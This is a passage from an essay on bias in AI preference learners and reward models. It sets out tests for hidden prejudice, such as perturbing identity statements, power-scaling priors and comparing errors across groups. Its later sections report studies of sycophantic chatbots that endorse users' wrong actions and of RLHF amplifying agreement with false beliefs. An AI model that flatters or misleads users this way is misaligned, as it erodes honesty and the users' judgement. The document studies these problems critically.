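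Freeman, Johnson and Stroessner (2024) reply to Cesario in *Accuracy in social judgment does not exclude the potential for bias*. Using statistical simulations and empirical work, they conclude that bias regularly accompanies even probabilistically accurate judgements. The restaurant example shows one way this can happen. Among people who dislike spicy food, those with Mexican names always get the wrong suggestion and everyone else gets the right one, so people with the same taste are treated differently. Ignoring names would remove this difference only by giving all of them the wrong dish, so it would be better to ask them whether they like spicy food.

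Antony has a different objection, that some generalisations are true only because of injustice. Saying that Harvard has few women scientists because women want to be mothers implies that women are like that by nature. It also draws attention away from the conditions that make them choose between motherhood and science. Repeating such an explanation can help to keep those conditions in place. Similarly, if the app keeps putting curries at the top of the screen for people with Mexican names, they will probably order more curries, and its records will seem to confirm the generalisation.

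A further view, called moral encroachment, is that the moral stakes of a belief can raise the amount of evidence needed to justify it. A 70% chance might then be enough to believe that a dish on an unfamiliar menu is spicy, but not enough to believe that a stranger wants it because of her name. The obvious reply is that moral stakes don't make a belief any likelier to be true or false, so they should affect only what we do about it. On this reply, if a correct guess does *b* units of good and a wrong one does *c* units of harm, the assistant should act on a guess with probability *p* only if

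*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong suggestion does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for making it is 50%, and a 70% chance of being right is enough. If a wrong suggestion does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 80%, and the assistant should find out more first. The estimate stays at 70% in both cases.

For Ana's assistant, this reply seems to capture most of what matters about moral encroachment, because the assistant's guesses affect her through its actions. The reply also allows that evidence can justify treatment that is still morally unacceptable, a possibility Johnson finds in Endre Begby's theory of prejudice. Waters and Honenberger recommend keeping an accurate asymmetry in a model but not using it to make unfair decisions. That could work in a hospital that uses group data to plan its stocks of medicine but not to decide whom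 to believe about pain. It is harder in an app that uses predictions only to choose what to show someone.

People also disagree about what counts as unfair. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased makes moral demands on others, such as repairing it or compensating its victims. In public policy, such demands need a justification that the people concerned could accept, and the paper opposes imposing egalitarian accounts of bias on them. This gives critics a reason to state which norm they think an assistant violates, but it doesn't justify letting the assistant's developers decide the matter alone, because their choice of norm affects users who never agreed to it.

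An accurate generalisation can therefore wrong someone, but it doesn't do so every time a learner uses it. If the app knows only Ana's name, putting a curry first on her screen once does little harm. Continuing to rely on her name after she has said what she likes would be insulting, even if the statistics were right.

### Three assumptions about Ana

The accounts give different verdicts on three things that the assistant might assume.

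| Assumption | When it would mislead | Would Ana endorse it? | What could correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes are stable from week to week | after an illness or early in a pregnancy | probably, for most foods | her next few meals |
| Her stated goals outrank her lapses | if she states goals to please other people | on Monday, but perhaps not on Friday | her later statements, if the assistant trusts them |
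| People of her background like spicy food | if she doesn't like it, or isn't Mexican | perhaps not, even if it is true | her own choices, unless the assistant explains them away |

The assumption about stable tastes is the easiest to defend. It is a bias on Johnson's view because it settles a question that Ana's past meals leave open, but it breaks no obvious norm and applies to everyone alike. It becomes less reliable as the record ages. If her taste for a dish has a 1% chance of changing each week, there is a 99% chance that last week's taste still holds, but only a 59% chance that it has never changed in a year. The assumption can also do harm in the wrong environment. If Ana used to drink wine every evening and has just given up alcohol, an assistant that kept suggesting wine would make it harder for her to stop.

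The rule about stated goals is harder to judge because it partly defines what would count as an error. Under Kelly's theory, we look for a genuine norm, but respecting Ana could mean holding her to her plan or accepting her choice on the night. Waters and Honenberger's question about accuracy has the same problem, although we can still object if the assistant applies the rule to Ana and not to a user with a different name. Ana's endorsement is probably the best guide. The assistant could ask her on a Monday what it should do on Fridays, and let her change her answer at any time.

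The assumption about Ana's background is the hardest to justify, even if the generalisation is true. It makes her do more than other users to correct a wrong guess, and the assistant would learn more from a few of her own choices than from her name. Deleting the name might not remove the assumption, because a system can learn the same pattern from other details, such as her neighbourhood or the language on her phone. Johnson calls this the proxy problem. But the assistant can ask Ana whether she likes chilli, without guessing where her family comes from.

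## Which tests can expose a harmful prejudice in a preference learner?

Anyone who reads the code for Ana's assistant can object if an engineer has written "people with Mexican names like spicy food" into it. But if the assistant learns that assumption from training data, the assumption is somewhere among millions of numbers in a network, and developers have to find it by testing. Five kinds of test can help them examine a preference learner, which is a value learner that works from people's choices or ratings.

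### Change the prior and keep the data

Statisticians find out how far a conclusion depends on a prior by changing the prior and recalculating. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, do this by raising the prior to a power α:

new P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)<sup>α</sup>

An α above 1 strengthens the prior, and one below 1 weakens it. The same adjustment is then made to P(data | hypothesis), which is roughly like having more or less of the same data.

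Suppose the assistant treats Ana's name as if it had already seen her accept 8 out of 10 spicy dishes. After she refuses ten more, it estimates a 40% chance that she will accept the next one. Squaring the prior raises this to 54%, while doubling the refusals lowers it to 27%. The prior and the data push the estimate in opposite directions, which Kallioinen and colleagues call prior-data conflict.

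The prediction about the lamb curry follows a different pattern. An assistant that initially considered the no-meat rule nine times as probable as each of its seven rivals put the chance that Ana refuses the curry at 75%. Squaring that prior raises the chance to 95%, and taking its square root lowers it to 60%. Counting the five meals twice changes nothing because all eight rules fit them perfectly, so the strength of the prediction depends on the prior alone.

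This kind of check can reveal unintended assumptions. In one case study, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from thirteen characteristics, such as age, weight and wrist size, and used the same prior for the effect of each. The check flagged wrist size. Wrists vary much less than waists do, so the shared prior, though loose for most characteristics, was tight for wrist size and pulled its estimated effect towards zero. With priors scaled to the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

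But a prior of zero stays at zero whatever power you raise it to. So the narrow assistant that considers only six rules would look perfectly robust. Its prediction that Ana will refuse the curry wouldn't change, even though it depends entirely on someone's choice of those six rules.

The check also flags sensible assumptions, because the no-meat rule affects the prediction about the curry just as a guess from Ana's name would. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the check stops flagging them. If a prior expresses real knowledge, it may be right to keep it even when it conflicts with the data.

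The closest equivalent to squaring a reward model's prior is to train on the same comparisons from a different base model, as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma. Nobody can square the prior itself, because nobody has written it down.

### Change one feature that shouldn't matter

Testers can also keep the learner the same and change its input. For example, they could give the assistant Ana's record under the name Anna Schmidt and see whether it suggests different meals.

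Changing just one feature of a chatbot's answer is harder. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this with length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result without the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. Three people compared the versions, and the majority decided which was better. The team tested four reward models and three language models that developers use as judges.

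The reward models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time. They also chose longer answers in 60.1% of pairs, although the extra words were padding.

A strong preference isn't necessarily a mistake. The reward models chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people often liked the lists too.

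Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The models may have turned slight tendencies in the data into strong ones. A preference for length is understandable because longer answers are often more complete, but a learner that rewards length will go wrong when someone pads an answer.

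Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, used the same approach to look for social bias. They trained reward models on pairs of Reddit comments, using votes to decide which comment was better, and then added short statements of identity to the start of comments. In one test, they gave a model trained on legal advice pairs of answers that were identical except that one began "I am a woman." The model preferred that answer in 98.8% of cases. It also preferred answers that began "I am black" to the same answers without it.

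The 98.8% figure doesn't show that the bonus is large, because even a tiny bonus decides every comparison when two answers are otherwise identical. To test whether the bonus could outweigh quality, Kumar and colleagues added the statements to answers of different quality. The model normally picked the better answer 79% of the time. When only the worse answer began "I am a woman", the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, so the bonus was large enough to outweigh some differences in quality. For a model trained on questions about human resources, adding "I am a man" to the better answer and "I am a woman" to the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, which is below chance.

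To reduce the bias, Kumar and colleagues added copies of the training examples with randomly chosen identity statements, keeping the original verdicts. This made the models' accuracy much less sensitive to the statements, with little loss in overall accuracy. But the method assumes that the statements never affect which answer is better. That is reasonable for a question about parking fines, but less so for one about what it is like to return to work after giving birth.

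Someone has to think of each feature and then make that judgement about it. An assistant that had learned to guess Ana's tastes from her neighbourhood would pass a test that changed only her name.

### Check whether any hypothesis fits

A learner may do badly because the truth isn't among the hypotheses it can consider. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) test for this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They use β, the number in the Boltzmann model that measures how consistently a person picks the better option. Most learners fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it along with the person's goal. If β is low for every goal the robot can represent, it infers that none of them probably explains what the person is doing.

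For example, Ben wants food that is spicy or hot but not both. None of the narrow assistant's six rules predicts his choices better than chance, so the best estimate of β is 0 for every rule, and Ben appears to choose at random. Few people choose food that way, so the developers should suspect that the assistant lacks the right rule.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. When the goal was to keep the cup away from a laptop, which the robot could represent, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave it high confidence in the correct goal. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which it couldn't represent, its confidence in every goal was low.

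But when the researchers changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. When the robot was shown such a path, it concluded with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. The no-meat rule could mislead the assistant in the same way if Ana avoids meat only in kitchens she shares with her partner.

Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as learners consider richer sets of hypotheses, because they can nearly always find one that roughly fits. More varied evidence would help, since a wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain everything a person does.

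The test can also raise a false alarm. When the goal was to keep the cup close to the table, the best path by the robot's measure went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked poor even though the robot could represent their goal. A low β can therefore mean a missing hypothesis, a clumsy demonstration or a badly defined goal.

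### Ask about the cases on which hypotheses disagree

If several hypotheses fit a person's choices, the simplest test is often to ask the person. Half of the eight rules that fit Ana's meals predict that she wants the lamb curry, and half predict that she doesn't. The rules also split evenly on the ham sandwich and the green salad, so her yes-or-no answers about the three dishes would identify the right rule. Asking about lentil soup again wouldn't help, because all eight rules predict that she wants it.

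A learner can easily ask its user the wrong questions, however. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an online article about AI alignment, considers the program that learned to tell bright photographs from dark ones instead of spotting tanks. If it could ask questions, it might show its user random patterns of medium brightness to find the exact boundary between bright and dark. The user would see no tanks and keep answering no. The program would then adjust its brightness threshold but continue to sort images by brightness instead of by whether they show tanks.

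Arbital suggests looking for a second concept that explains the same examples, perhaps by preventing the program from learning the first one again. The program could then request a label for a picture that the two concepts classify differently, such as a tank photographed in different light from the tanks in the examples.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way for robots to choose their questions. A robot first learns from demonstrations, and an earlier method identifies which features of the task the person taught well, which remain unclear and which are irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its guesses about the unclear ones and assumes the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then shows the person two movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.

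In simulations, robots that used this method earned 13% more reward after five questions than robots that used a standard method, and 11.3% more after ten. Merker and colleagues also tested it with 12 people. Some questions came with an explanation of which feature the robot was unsure about, such as how far to keep the cup from a person. The new method and the explanations each helped the robot learn, and they helped more together.

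The results are encouraging, but the researchers told the participants which goals to pursue, such as keeping the mug upright. The study therefore shows that a robot can recover assigned goals faster, but people's own values may be less definite. The robot also received a correct list of the unclear features. In the simulations, it sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for an unclear one, so it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

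Directing someone's attention can also change the answer. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. In simulations with one unclear feature, robots that gave explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the rest. Similarly, if the assistant asks Ana to think only about her health when comparing fruit with cake, it won't learn how much her health matters to her at her mother's birthday party.

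### Compare errors across groups and settings

A learner that is accurate on average may still serve some people badly. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Mire and others, who showed that reward models penalise African American Language. Developers can look for such problems by measuring errors separately for each group.

Developers have to choose carefully which users to compare. Suppose an assistant suggests spicy dishes only to people with Mexican names, 70% of whom like them, compared with 40% of other users. It is right for 70% of the first group and 60% of the second, so it seems to serve people with Mexican names better. Developers will see the unfairness only if they compare users who dislike spicy food, because the assistant is wrong for all of those with Mexican names and right for all the others.

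Kumar's results show that comparing accuracy by group can also miss a bias. When both answers to a legal question began with the same statement of identity, the reward model's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, whichever group the statement named. Yet the same model preferred "I am a woman" to no statement 98.8% of the time. The bias affected its choices only when the two answers differed in the identity they stated.

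Testing in new settings can reveal other problems. Statements of identity generally helped an answer in the Reddit data but hurt it in Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers, perhaps because such statements look odd coming from a machine. A developer who tested only one kind of data would have been wrong about the direction of the bias in the other.

New settings can also show whether a correction generalises. Kumar and colleagues trained models on examples with added statements about race, then tested the models with statements about gender. The gender statements affected accuracy less than they had before this training, but more than if the training had included gender, so the correction gave some protection against a bias it hadn't covered.

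The groups don't have to be demographic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for ratings that shift with the rater's state. For instance, developers might compare the ratings people give at the start of a working day with those they give at the end.

These comparisons are less certain for small groups. With 100 people in a group, a measured error rate of 20% has a margin of about eight percentage points either way. More fundamentally, developers can't count errors without knowing the right answers. They usually judge a reward model by its agreement with human ratings, so this test can't detect mistakes that are also in the ratings.

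### Do people value flattery, or does it mislead them?

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she shouted at her partner for forgetting to buy her lunch. The chatbot says she was right to be angry, and she gives the answer five stars. A learner can't determine from this rating alone whether she values being told she is right or was misled by the flattery.

Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged that the writer did behave badly, the models still endorsed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

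The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality.

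These are good reasons for concern, though the researchers measured what people intended right after a conversation, not whether they later apologised. To count the change as harm, we also have to assume that making amends was the better choice. It often is, but a woman whose partner bullies her may need to hear that she did nothing wrong.

Training on ratings can greatly magnify a small preference for agreement. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 1 point higher than every correction. By the formula for training a chatbot on rewards, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*<sup>β</sup>, where β is how much the reward counts. With β = 1, the trained chatbot agrees 54% of the time, and with β = 3, it agrees 90% of the time.

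In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this process and test it on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

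Shapira and colleagues regard sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling. If they are right, a reward model could predict every rating and still train a chatbot to flatter. They suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, sycophancy should be worse when the people who write the questions also rate the answers.

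Bharadwaj's results fit that idea. People who compared answers to someone else's question chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Cheng's participants, discussing their own conflicts, preferred sycophantic answers. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

After Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to avoid sycophancy, the models disagreed with people on 44.4% of pairs, up from 40.6%. The models had already chosen the sycophantic version less often than people did, and the training made them choose it even less. This made the models worse if ratings show what people value, but it may have made them better if flattery misleads people.

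Each verdict on Ana's five stars therefore needs a normative assumption.

| Verdict | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
| She values being told she is right | Her rating is a reliable sign of what she wants |
| The flattery misled her | She cares more about the truth or her relationship than about feeling right |
| She wants comfort tonight and honest advice tomorrow | Her values include both, and a rating given tonight captures only the comfort |

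The assistant could ask Ana a week later whether the advice was good. Her answer would be useful evidence, but treating it as correct assumes that she judges better once she is calm. That assumption seems reasonable for a quarrel, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether she enjoyed a party.

Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for agreeing with a false belief by just enough to keep the trained chatbot from agreeing more often than the base model did. In the example above, a reduction of 1 point would return agreement to 30%. This works in theory for factual questions, where developers can check which beliefs are false. But it treats the base model's rate of agreement as acceptable, and developers have no list of facts for checking whether Ana was right to shout.

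### When both explanations predict the same behaviour

Further evidence can sometimes distinguish between two accounts of a person's values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a person who evaluates blocks of computer code and doesn't notice that one contains a security flaw. The feedback fits both the true reward function and one that rewards security flaws. A learner that knows how the person perceives the code can sometimes work out the right reward function. Someone could also point out the flaw and ask for a new evaluation.

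Other pairs of explanations predict all the same observable evaluations, answers and choices. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal of Ana's values implies that the assistant should order her cake instead of fruit, but every question would get the same answer if the reversal were true. Changing the prior would show that the conclusion depends on it, but not which prior is right.

The tests are therefore most useful when a false assumption would eventually lead to a wrong prediction, as with Ana's taste for spicy food, and least useful when the assumption determines what counts as a mistake, as with her cake.

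| Test | Her tastes are stable | Her stated goals outrank her lapses | People of her background like spicy food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prior | Predictions move most for foods she hasn't eaten lately | Friday's order can switch from fruit to cake, however many Fridays are on record | Predictions move a lot for new users, and less for Ana as her record grows |
| Change one feature | Move old meals to last week and see how much the predictions change | Give the same record and remark to a user with another name; the order should stay the same | Change only her name, then only her neighbourhood; the suggestions should stay the same |
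| Check the fit | A run of surprising meals suggests that her tastes have changed | No warning, because the cake fits both as a lapse and as a treat | No warning if the assistant explains away every refusal |
| Ask her | "Do you still like lentil soup?" | "What should I order on Fridays?", though using her answer assumes that her statements count | "Do you like chilli?" |
| Compare errors | Look for more errors after an illness or a move | Developers must first decide whether the cake was an error | Compare users who dislike spicy food, with and without Mexican names |
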